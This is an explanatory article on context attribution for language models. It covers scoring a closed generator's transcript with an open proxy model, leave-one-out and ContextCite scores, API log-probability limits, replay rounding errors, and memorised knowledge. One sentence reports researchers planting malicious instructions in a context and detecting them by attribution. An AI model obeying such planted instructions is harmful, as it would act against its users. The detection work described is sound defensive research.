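# Explaining a closed language model's output with a different model

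## How a language model writes, and what an attribution score claims

A large language model writes text in response to other text, such as a question, a set of documents, earlier turns of a conversation or web search results. Attribution is the attempt to work out which parts of that input shaped the output. An attribution method divides the input into pieces, called sources, and gives each source a score for how much it contributed. A source may be a sentence, a paragraph, a single word, a tool result or a step in the model's own written reasoning. People use the scores to add citations to an answer, to look for bias, and to check whether a model's explanation of its answer matches what drove it.

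Many of the most widely used models are closed, meaning that the company that trained the model runs it on its own servers and sells access to the output without releasing the parameters. Most attribution methods need more than the output, so researchers often give the finished text to a second, open model and compute the scores on that model. The model that wrote the text is called the generator, and the second model is called the proxy (some papers say "surrogate"). Whether the proxy's scores hold for the generator depends on what an attribution score measures, and understanding that requires knowing roughly how a model generates text.

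### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka (2026) converts the prompt "The capital of Germany is" into the token numbers 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374. The model uses such a list to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the probabilities add up to 1.

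A decoding rule picks one token from these probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "grey" and "overcast" are likely continuations and "sugary" is very unlikely. Suppose the vocabulary holds only these three words, with invented logits of 3, 2 and −4. Softmax gives "grey" 0.73, "overcast" 0.27 and "sugary" less than 0.001. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, "grey". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which temperature and top-p can change. Temperature is a constant that divides the logits before the softmax. At 0.5, "grey" rises to 0.88, and at 2 it falls to 0.61 while "sugary" rises to almost 0.02. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability is at least p. With p at 0.9, it keeps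 "grey" and "overcast".

The chosen token joins the end of the input and the computation runs again. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, write the step as

y(i) ~ p( · | X, y(1), …, y(i−1) )

where X is the input, y(i) is the i-th token of the output and "~" means "drawn from". Every token after the first therefore depends on the output so far as well as on the prompt. A source can act at one remove, by making an early word likely which then makes the later words likely.

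No source explains the random draw itself. If "overcast" comes out, the input accounts for its probability of 0.27, and chance accounts for its being drawn. In Claude, Anthropic's family of models, the draw now follows a hidden rule. Anthropic uses a secret key and the few preceding words to settle such choices, so that anyone with the key can later recognise the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude Opus 5.5 and many older models among those that do this. An outsider cannot reconstruct the draw. Attribution methods mostly avoid the problem by scoring the probability of the recorded token and ignoring how it was drawn.

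Attribution methods usually work with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability. A token with probability 1 has log-probability 0, one with probability 0.5 has −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has −4.61. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-probability of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A single pass of a model over the finished text (a replay) computes all of them.

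### Attention weights

Today's large language models are, with few exceptions, transformers: stacks of layers, each of which contains several attention heads. A head is the component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. At position t it computes a query vector q(t), and for every position j up to and including t it has a key vector k(j) and a value vector v(j). The attention weight that the head gives to position j is

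a(t, j) = exp( q(t)·k(j) / √d ) / Σ exp( q(t)·k(m) / √d )

where the sum runs over all positions m from 1 to t, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. This is the softmax again, applied to positions in the text instead of words in the vocabulary. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

An attention weight of 0.6 means that one value vector gets 60% of the weight in one head's sum. It doesn't show what that vector contains or whether any later layer uses it. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads also has 1,024 attention weights for every pair of tokens, rather than a single one.

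### The main families of attribution methods

The most direct way to score a source is to delete it and measure how far the probability of the recorded output falls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence similarly: tokens influence a model if removing them would substantially affect what it generates. One can delete sources one by one, or delete many random subsets and fit a linear surrogate to the results, as LIME and ContextCite do. The surrogate is a simple regression with one coefficient per source, and the coefficients serve as the scores. It is not a language model, and so differs from a proxy. To check the fit, one can delete further random subsets, add up the scores of the remaining sources each time, and see whether the sums rank the outcomes in the same order as the actual probabilities. Removal is slow because each deletion requires another pass through the model, and an ordinary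 linear surrogate applies only to the example it was fitted on.

Gradient methods estimate a source's effect without deleting it. The model represents each input token as a vector, and the derivative of the output's log-probability with respect to that vector measures how quickly the log-probability changes when the vector changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes these derivatives for all the sources. But deleting a sentence is not a small change, so the gradient only approximates its effect. Computing the gradient also requires access to the model's parameters and, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, significant extra computation and memory.

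Attention methods use weights that the model has already computed, so they take very little extra compute, but it is hard to know which heads to read. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the small open model Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. Head 4 of layer 19 gave high weights to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the relevant part of the answer. Head 22 of layer 6 and head 10 of layer 25 gave high weights to apparently unrelated parts of the match report. An average over all heads mixes the two kinds, and earlier work had found attention-based scores accurate for some models and badly wrong for others. The team's own method, AT2, uses attention to approximate the effect of deleting text, learning one coefficient per head from deletions on a training set. It performs about as well as methods that make many deletions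 for every new example.

### The leave-one-out score

The simplest removal score has an exact form, which Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use as their reference measure. Let R be the recorded response and C the context, with the user's question held fixed throughout:

score(i) = log p(R | C) − log p(R | C without source i)

For N sources this takes N + 1 passes, one with the full context and one for each deletion.

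For example, a context has three sentences: a museum opened in 1931; it moved to a new building in 1987; admission is free on Sundays. The question is when the museum moved, and the recorded response is "In 1987", treated here as two tokens for simplicity. In each row below, the first factor is the probability of "In" and the second is the probability of "1987" after "In". These probabilities are again invented.

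| Context | Probability of "In 1987" | Log-probability | Score of the deleted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | −0.33 | – |
| Without the opening in 1931 | 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| Without the move in 1987 | 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008 | −4.83 | 4.50 |
| Without the Sunday admission | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | −0.33 | 0.00 |

A score of 4.50 means that the response is 90 times as likely with the sentence as without it. The sentence about 1931 has a negative score because it contains a competing year, and removing it makes the recorded answer slightly more probable.

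If we add a fourth sentence, "Attendance has doubled since the move in 1987", both sentences with the right year may score close to zero, because either can supply the year without the other. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared the score of a whole paragraph with the sum of its sentences' scores and found a correlation of 0.97, so redundancy within paragraphs probably distorted the scores little there. Duplicates spread over several documents could distort them more. The score also depends on length, since a total of 4.50 can come from one token with a large drop, as in the table, or from 45 tokens that each drop by 0.1. If R is only the last sentence of a long answer, the earlier sentences count as fixed input, so a source that influenced R through them may get almost no credit.

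### What closed services expose

Computing the formula on the generator itself requires the probability that the generator assigns to a given text. The large providers' APIs give only partial access to this probability, and for many of the newest models they give none.

OpenAI documents the fullest access. The interface in its *Create chat completion* can return the log-probability of each output token, along with up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. A token outside the top 20 gets the placeholder value −9999. The response format has no field for gradients or attention weights. However, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability, temperature and top-p options unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support that setting, so they can still return log-probabilities with reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1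 Sol do not support it.

Anthropic does not provide log-probabilities. According to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers access to Claude through OpenAI's software tools, the service ignores requests for them and always leaves that field of the response empty. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of its comparison of open and closed models for the same reason.

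Google's support for log-probabilities is less clear. The code in Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* prints the log-probability of each chosen token and of its top alternatives. But on Google's developer forum, the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quotes an error message that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another user, J_Kvt, got no values from those two models, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. These are users' reports, and Google may change the behaviour.

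Even where log-probabilities are available, they rarely suffice for the formula, because they cover the tokens the model has just generated, not a text that the user supplies. If the user deletes a source and asks again, the model may write a different answer. The tokens of the recorded answer then appear among the top alternatives only at the first position or two, if at all. This is good enough for one-word answers. Chlenski and colleagues restricted their study to classification tasks, where the likely labels are few and predictable, and used the difference between the log-probabilities of two labels. They expect many more missing values for open-ended text.

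Current models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the visible text can also omit this reasoning. OpenAI counts the reasoning tokens in the usage statistics, but the message format in that interface has no field for their content. Anthropic's compatibility layer leaves out Claude's thinking, though Anthropic's own interface can return a summary of it. The generator had the reasoning in its context when it wrote the answer, but anyone who scores the transcript later does not have it.

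### Three things a score can mean

If a method gives the sentence about the museum's move a high score, a reader could take this to mean that the sentence supports the answer. A person can check whether it does by reading the sentence and the answer, without knowing anything about the model. Liu and colleagues note that a lot of earlier work tested attribution this way, by comparing it with human annotations.

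A reader could also conclude that the generator's output depended on the sentence, meaning that the answer would have been less probable without it. This is a claim about one particular model, and showing that the sentence supports the answer does not establish it. A generator that had learned the museum's history in training might answer "1987" with or without the sentence. The sentence would then support the answer but have a leave-one-out score near zero. Conversely, an instruction such as "begin with the word In" can make the recorded wording far more probable without giving any evidence about when the museum moved. Testing dependence requires the generator's own probabilities, or new answers from it after a deletion.

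The strongest reading is that the generator's internal computation used the sentence in a particular way, for instance that a certain attention head attended to "1987" and copied it into the answer. Dependence does not establish this, since two models could assign the same probabilities to every text, and so have identical leave-one-out scores, while computing those probabilities differently. Chlenski and colleagues state that their removal scores measure the causal effect of changing the input, not a complete internal mechanism. In their geometric account of a two-label task, the effect of a deletion on the answer equals the change in the model's final internal vector, projected onto a single direction. A deletion can therefore move that vector a long way at right angles to that direction without changing the odds of the two labels. Checking a claim about internal computation requires the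 generator's activations, which only the provider has if the model is closed.

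## Scoring a transcript with the model that wrote it

Anyone who has the generator's parameters doesn't need a proxy. They can give the generator its prompt and finished answer as one text, run a single forward pass, and read off the probability of each token in the answer and the attention weights behind it. This reproduces what happened during writing because attention at position t sums only over positions 1 to t, so later tokens don't affect it.

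### Why one pass is enough

Suppose a model is given the five-token prompt "The capital of Germany is" and answers "Berlin" followed by a full stop. To choose "Berlin", the model computes a vector for each of the five positions, layer by layer, and turns the final vector at position 5 into logits. "Berlin" then becomes token 6. The model computes a query, a key and a value for position 6, compares the query with all six keys, and gets the logits for the next token. It does not recompute positions 1 to 5, because serving software keeps their keys and values in memory (the KV cache). This works only because a later token cannot change them.

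A replay processes all six positions in parallel. In the first layer, the key and value at a position depend only on the token there and its place in the sequence. The attention output at position 5 mixes the values from positions 1 to 5, so it depends only on the first five tokens. Each later layer builds on the previous layer's outputs under the same restriction, so the logits at position 5 also depend only on those tokens. "Berlin" is in the replayed text, but it does not affect the computation at position 5. The logits and attention weights there are therefore the same as when the model chose "Berlin".

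The positions are easy to misread by one. The attention weights that led to "Berlin" are at position 5, where the token is "is". The weights at position 6, where the token is "Berlin", led to the full stop.

All this holds exactly if both runs use the same parameters, tokens, full context and arithmetic, but the arithmetic usually differs a little. The open-source attribution library Captum can score in a single pass or token by token, and its *LLM Attribution Classes* documentation warns that the single pass is more efficient but may give slightly different logits.

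Only the pass with the full context repeats a computation the generator performed when it wrote the transcript. When an attribution method deletes a source, it creates a text the generator never processed. The pass on that text computes the probability the generator would have given the same words after the shorter context.

### Missing context and changed tokens

Transcripts often lack part of what the generator received. For example, chat software wraps a user's message in a template before the model receives it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the templates used in its experiments. The one for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct adds a system message identifying the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. The one for two DeepSeek-R1 models ends with a tag that opens the reasoning. A copy of the question and answer would contain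 neither. A commercial service may also add a much longer system prompt. If that prompt contains an instruction such as "begin with the word In", a replay without it will give "In" too low a probability and may attribute the remaining probability to the wrong source.

Removed reasoning can do more damage. Suppose the generator wrote "the second sentence gives 1987" in its hidden reasoning and then answered "In 1987". It could copy the year from that reasoning, but a replay without the reasoning has to get it from the document. The replay may still give "1987" a high probability and assign a clear score to the right sentence, but its attention weights would come from a computation the generator didn't perform, and nothing in the result would show that the reasoning was missing.

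Most services return text instead of token numbers, and converting the text back does not always restore the original tokens. A model might write "1987" as "19" and "87", while the tokeniser would split the finished text into "198" and "7". The replay would then score a sequence the model did not produce. Storing the token numbers avoids the problem.

Quantisation rounds a model's numbers to fewer bits to save memory. If a provider serves quantised weights and the replay uses the original ones, the two runs use slightly different models. Serving software can also round the keys and values stored in the KV cache. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists 8-bit KV cache storage among the differences between serving and training software, along with the order of additions in attention and where programs round intermediate results.

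### Rounding errors

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. When a model runs on graphics processors, the order of additions depends partly on how many requests are handled together, so other users' traffic can change the last digits of someone's logits. Replay adds another difference because it processes the tokens in parallel, whereas the generator produced them one by one. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) gives this as one reason training software and serving software produce different results.

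The effects on new text can be large. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 (effectively greedy decoding) and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used programs that keep the order of additions the same regardless of the number of requests, all 1,000 responses were identical.

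Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the answers to over 90% of a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point in the common 16-bit format BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. At one point of divergence, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run, compared with 46.64% and 46.65% in the second.

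A replay is much less fragile than these figures suggest, because the recorded tokens are fixed and one changed choice cannot alter the rest of the text. The relevant variation is in the probability of each recorded token. For "know", the log-probability changed by about 0.06. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation over 50 runs for the ten most probable tokens at each position, stopping where the texts diverged. Roughly 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

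That result is less reassuring for attribution than it looks, since attribution scores use logarithms. A small probability can hardly move in absolute terms, but its logarithm can. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact relation. If two programs give the same token probabilities p and q, and their log-odds differ by ε, then

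p / q = p + (1 − p) · exp(ε)

When ε is 0.1, the log-probability differs by 0.001 if p is 0.99, by 0.05 if p is 0.5, and by 0.10 if p is 0.01. Deleting an important source often leaves the recorded answer with a low probability, which is where the noise is greatest. An error of 0.1 hardly matters when a score of 4.50 comes from one token. But if the score comes from 45 tokens that each drop by 0.1, no drop is larger than the noise, and the total is reliable only to the extent that the errors cancel.

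The closest measurement of replay comes from reinforcement learning, where one program writes answers and another, with the same parameters, recomputes the log-probabilities of the recorded tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces one sentence by the open model Qwen3-8B. The two programs nearly agreed at most positions. After "The problem states", however, the writing program chose "that", while the recomputation gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. In training runs with a smaller model, the average gap was small, but the largest gaps were near 1.0 in log-probability, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. When both programs used the same code and a fixed order of additions, the log-probabilities matched to the last bit. Replaying sequentially written text in parallel therefore need not cause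 a mismatch, though ordinary software does cause one.

The gaps between the two programs' results can be much larger in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has layers with many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In a model without experts, Yu and colleagues found gaps that looked like ordinary rounding error. In a mixture-of-experts model, most gaps were also tiny, but a minority were very large, and they grew as the two programs routed tokens to different experts in more layers. An existing remedy makes both programs use the same experts, which requires recording the routing as well as the text.

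Even an exact replay recovers only the probabilities, not the random draw. At temperature 0, a rounding error may decide between two close candidates, as with "know" and "have". The replay also returns the probabilities before temperature and top-p unless the analyst reapplies those settings. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this difference in settings as a source of mismatch separate from rounding. An attribution method can still measure how a source shifts the odds between two candidates, such as "overcast" and "grey" in the weather example, by computing log p("overcast") − log p("grey") with and without the source.

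### ContextCite

The best-known method for attributing an answer on the model that wrote it is probably ContextCite. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, divide the context into d sources, usually sentences, and describe each altered context by a list v of d zeros and ones, where 0 means that the source is absent. The method has three steps:

1. Draw n such lists at random, so that each source is present about half the time.
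2. For each list, compute f(v), the probability that the model gives to the original response after the altered context. The response itself stays fixed. Convert f to log( f / (1 − f) ), which has no upper or lower limit. For a long response f is tiny, and this is almost the same as the log-probability.
3. Fit the linear surrogate b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d to the converted values, with the coefficients w as the scores.

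One of the team's examples has 98 sentences and only 32 altered contexts. With fewer measurements than unknowns, ordinary regression has infinitely many solutions. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, which minimises the squared prediction error plus λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), where λ is a constant. The penalty makes most coefficients exactly zero. This suits the problem because the team found that a statement usually depends on only a few sources, even in a long context. In the example, two sentences appeared to be mainly responsible, and removing both had close to the sum of their separate effects.

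Random removal also handles duplicates better than leave-one-out, which can give them scores of zero. Suppose the log-probability of the museum answer falls by 4.5 only when both sentences with the year 1987 are missing. Under random removal, each sentence is absent half the time. Removing one sentence lowers the log-probability by 4.5 when the other is absent and has no effect when it is present, so a linear fit gives each sentence 2.25 before the LASSO penalty shrinks the scores. This divides the credit more fairly, but a sum of two separate scores can't represent the fact that either sentence is enough on its own.

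Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering sets and one set of news summaries. They deleted the highest-scoring sources and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability, then checked whether the scores predicted the effect of new random deletions. With 32 altered contexts, ContextCite matched or beat scores from attention, gradients, semantic similarity and leave-one-out. They also planted malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. These tests compare the scores with probabilities from the model that wrote the answer, so they support claims about what that model's output depends on.

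### When earlier output predicts later output

To explain a single statement in a long answer, ContextCite scores the probability of that statement given the context, the question and the preceding part of the response. This score can hide part of a source's influence.

Suppose the museum answer reads "It moved in 1987. The 1987 building is still in use." The invented probabilities below show the effect of deleting the sentence about the move.

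| Token | Probability with the source | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "1987" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| Second "1987" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The second "1987" barely depends on the source once the first has been written, since the model can copy the year from its own previous sentence. The year still came from the document by way of the first sentence, but someone who scored only the second sentence would get 0.01 and might conclude that the document had nothing to do with it.

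Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that such scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things: the quantity to explain (a logit, a probability or a log-probability), what stays fixed, which part of the output is the target, how the model generates text, and which pieces of the input can receive a score. Nguyen distinguishes three set-ups for ordinary language models. A local attribution explains one token and scores both the prompt and the earlier output. A prompt-conditioned attribution also explains one token, but keeps the earlier output fixed and scores only the prompt. A span-level attribution explains the summed log-probabilities of the tokens in a stretch of output and scores only the prompt.

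In the museum case, a local attribution of the second "1987" would give most of the credit to the first one. The prompt-conditioned score of the source is 0.01, and the span-level score over both sentences is 2.21 if no other token changes. All three results are correct. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading a local attribution as an explanation of the prompt's role. In his example, a summary contains an invented fact. The attribution map for the invented word puts most of the weight on the words just before it, and a developer concludes that the source document played no part.

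Nguyen measured how much credit the earlier output takes. He used OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open mixture-of-experts model, on 120 questions from a public question-answering set, with greedy answers of up to 16 tokens. The method was Integrated Gradients, which moves in small steps from a blank input, where all token vectors are zero, to the real one and adds up the gradients on the way. Averaged over the questions, the shares of the total attribution were:

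| Part of the input | Share |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| The answer so far | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

Much of the template's share fell on the token that marks the beginning of the text, which tends to absorb attention without carrying content. The answer so far received slightly more than the question. When Nguyen kept the answer so far fixed and scored only the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed. Its rank correlation with the first ranking was 0.63, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens were the same. Explaining the log-probability instead of the logit changed the ranking about as much, with a correlation of 0.57.

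These figures come from one method, one model and short answers, so the shares could be quite different in a long report. The problem still seems likely to go in the same direction, because longer answers contain more earlier output that a method can credit.

For the invented fact in the summary, Nguyen recommends keeping the summary fixed up to the invented word and scoring only the document. The document then no longer shares credit with the summary's earlier words, but its score still leaves out any influence that passed through them. In the museum case, this gives exactly the 0.01. Nguyen states that such scores describe the prompt's contribution given the earlier output, not its whole effect. One can find the rest by scoring the first "1987" as a source for the second, and then the document as a source for the first. Nguyen also mentions CAGE, a 2025 method by Walker and Ewetz that accounts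 for the influence of earlier generated text.

### Scoring the old answer or generating a new one

The other way to include indirect influence is to delete the source and let the model write again. Suppose that the new answers keep the two-sentence form, and that the second sentence has "1987" with probability 0.02 whenever the first sentence gives some other year. With the source present, the second sentence then contains "1987" with probability

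0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.893

and without the source with probability

0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.116

The difference in log-probability is 2.04, almost as much as for the first occurrence. The fixed-text score for the same token in the same model is 0.01 because it measures only what the source adds once the earlier sentence is there. The regeneration score of 2.04 also includes the source's effect on that earlier sentence.

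Regeneration also handles wording differently from scoring the original text. If removing a source changes the model's answer from "In 1987" to "The year was 1987", the original text may lose most of its probability even though the answer is the same. Someone comparing the regenerated answer with the original can ignore such rewording, but they have to decide which differences count, and a long answer may change in many ways at once.

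The main drawback of regenerating answers is sampling noise. Two forward passes are enough to compute the change from 0.99 to 0.98 in the table, but detecting a difference of that size by counting new answers would take over a thousand answers with the source and as many without it. A change from 0.9 to 0.1 can be detected with only a handful of answers. Regeneration doesn't require access to probabilities, however, so it can still be used as a check on closed models.

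Cohen-Wang and colleagues used both procedures in sequence. They scored Llama-3-8B's original answers with ContextCite, kept only the highest-scoring sources, and had the model answer again from those alone. On two question-answering sets, the new answers matched the reference answers better than the originals did, so the selected sources contained enough to answer well. But because the answers had changed, the gain does not confirm that the scores explained the original wording. Nguyen likewise argues that a test of a span-level attribution should delete parts of the prompt and score the original text again, because generating new text addresses a different question.

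## Scoring a transcript with a different model

Replaying a transcript requires a model's parameters, but any model can be used, not just the one that generated the transcript. The softmax never makes a token's probability exactly zero, so every text has a log-probability under every model. An analyst can paste a closed model's prompt and answer into an open model and compute the leave-one-out scores there. Liu and colleagues, who use small models to approximate the scores of large ones, note that the proxy only has to emulate how likely the generator is to produce the response in a given context, and need not produce the response itself.

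The proxy uses its own tokeniser and chat template. "1987" may be one token in one model and two in another, so the analyst can't always match scores token by token, but can still compare totals for a word or sentence. Whether those totals hold for the generator depends on how the two models differ, and some differences don't matter.

### Which mismatches cancel

For a recorded response R, let d be the proxy's log-probability minus the generator's:

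d(C) = log p_proxy(R | C) − log p_generator(R | C)

Subtracting the generator's leave-one-out score for source i from the proxy's and rearranging the four terms gives

score_proxy(i) − score_generator(i) = d(C) − d(C without i)

This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any two models and any response. If the mismatch is the same with and without the source, it cancels, so a proxy can imitate the generator's style badly and still attribute correctly. In the museum example, the generator began its answer with "In" 80% of the time. A proxy that usually gives the bare year might begin with "In" only 20% of the time, whatever the context. It would assign the answer a quarter of the generator's probability, and d would be −1.39 in every context, but the two models' scores would be identical.

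Chlenski and colleagues point out a related cancellation in yes-or-no tasks. Two models can seem to agree closely just because both separate the questions whose answer is "true" from those whose answer is "false". Attribution compares the same question with and without a given sentence, which cancels that separation, so it is a harder test of agreement.

The term d(C) appears in the gap for every source, so a mismatch on the full context adds the same amount to all the proxy's scores and can't change their order. Only differences between the values of d after each deletion can change it. The obvious check on a proxy is whether it would give the same answer to the full prompt, but that check concerns only d(C) and so doesn't test whether the proxy ranks the sources correctly.

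Some mismatches vary with the source but still do little harm. Chlenski and colleagues consider an idealised pair of models in which a linear transformation turns the proxy's final internal vector into the generator's and preserves the direction that separates two labels. Each of the generator's scores is then the proxy's score multiplied by the same constant. If the constant is 1.5, a score of 2 on the proxy corresponds to 3 on the generator, and the ranking is unchanged.

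Source-dependent mismatch can affect long responses more, since d is a sum over tokens. A mismatch of 0.02 per token is negligible in a two-word answer, but over 200 tokens it adds up to 4 if it always has the same sign. That is nearly as large as the score of 4.50 for the sentence about the museum's move.

### What the average score measures

A transcript is one draw from the many responses the generator could have written. Averaged over all of them, the proxy's score for source i is

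KL(generator with C, proxy without i) − KL(generator with C, proxy with C)

Here KL(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log p(R) − log q(R) over responses R drawn from p. It is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. The formula comes from adding and subtracting log p_generator(R | C) inside the proxy's score, then taking the average. This result also follows from the definitions, without any assumption about how similar the models are.

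The first divergence measures how badly the proxy predicts the generator's text without the source, and the second measures the same thing with the source. Their difference is how much the source helps the proxy predict the text. The formula doesn't include how the generator behaves when the source is deleted, although the generator's own score depends on it.

When the proxy is the generator, the second divergence is zero and the average can't be negative. A single response can still have a negative score, as the museum answer did for the sentence about 1931. With a separate proxy, even the average can be negative. For example, a document may contain a false claim that the proxy tends to repeat and the generator tends to ignore. The claim then makes the generator's text harder for the proxy to predict.

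Research on machine translation uses a closely related average. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021) compares the cross-entropy of translations (their average negative log-probability) under a model that sees the surrounding context and under one that doesn't. This result also depends on both the text and the model that scores it.

### A memorised date

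Suppose the generator learned the museum's history during training and the proxy did not. The recorded answer is "1987", and the analyst deletes the sentence that states it. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Model | Probability of "1987" with the sentence | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Proxy | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.81 |

Given the full document, both models answer "1987", and their probabilities for it differ by only five percentage points. But the proxy's score is about 70 times the generator's, because the proxy gets the date from the document, while the generator would have given it anyway. In the notation above, d is −0.054 with the sentence and −3.807 without it, so the gap is 3.753.

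Averaging over answers doesn't help. If "1931" is the only other possible answer, the proxy's average score is 3.52 − 0.02 = 3.50, and the generator's is 0.02.

Each score is correct for the model that produced it. The proxy's high score can help a reader find the sentence that supports the date, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the generator needed that sentence. The opposite error can occur if the proxy has memorised the date and the generator has not. The proxy then gives a very low score to a sentence that the generator's answer depended on.

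The transcript doesn't show which case applies. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour shows that a passage in its context was also in its training data. The study gave nine open models Wikipedia passages from before and after a cut-off date. Likelihood tests on the passages distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing the models' internal vectors with and without the passage reached 0.71 to 0.95, and adding features of the output text and output probabilities barely improved the result. This comparison detects exposure in training, which makes recall possible, but it doesn't establish that the model recalled a particular answer. Outsiders also can't run it on a closed model, because they don't have access to the internal vectors.

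### Measuring the effect of stored knowledge

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested the memorised-date problem. They took three open models and fine-tuned a copy of each on cybersecurity texts. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they built a context from six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts not used in the fine-tuning. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to smooth the six passages into one document, then ranked the passages by attribution score on the original model and on the copy.

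Two of the four attribution methods, ContextCite and AttriBoT, were described earlier. TracLLM searches long contexts by deleting parts of them, and TokenShapley uses the model's internal vectors instead of its output probabilities. The table shows the rank-biased overlap between the two rankings, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top places.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
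|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orders of six passages would score a little over 0.3 on this measure, so the lowest values are close to chance. The original and the copy share an architecture, a tokeniser and nearly all their training, while a proxy from a different company would share much less with the generator. But the fine-tuning covered exactly the material in half of each context, a stronger manipulation than most real overlaps in training data. Fine-tuning may also have changed the rankings in ways unrelated to the new knowledge, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

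The sizes of the scores changed as expected from the example. Scores from the three methods that use log-probabilities shifted lower after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores kept roughly the same distribution, but its rankings changed about as much as the others'.

Trinh and colleagues count these changes as failures. In their view, a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already has the information, and they call a score "a property of the context-model pair". Someone who wants to measure dependence would disagree, since a model that can answer without a passage depends on it less. On either view, the results are evidence against using one model's scores for another. One also can't repair the scores afterwards. When the team used them to identify passages from the fine-tuning texts, the best result was 52% correct, against 50% for guessing.

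Telling the generator to rely on the documents doesn't ensure that it will. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models told to answer only from the context still did worse when the context contradicted what they had learned in training. The context also affected their answers when they were told to use only their stored knowledge.

### Facts that only the larger model recalls

Many closed models are probably larger than the open models that analysts can run, and larger models recall more facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked the 8,913 references they got with an automated system. For the 16 models with a known size and no mixture of experts, they fitted the formula

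quality = σ( α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ )

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation across four model families, and 74% to 94% within single families. In three of the families, a tenfold increase in size raised the quality of recall by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

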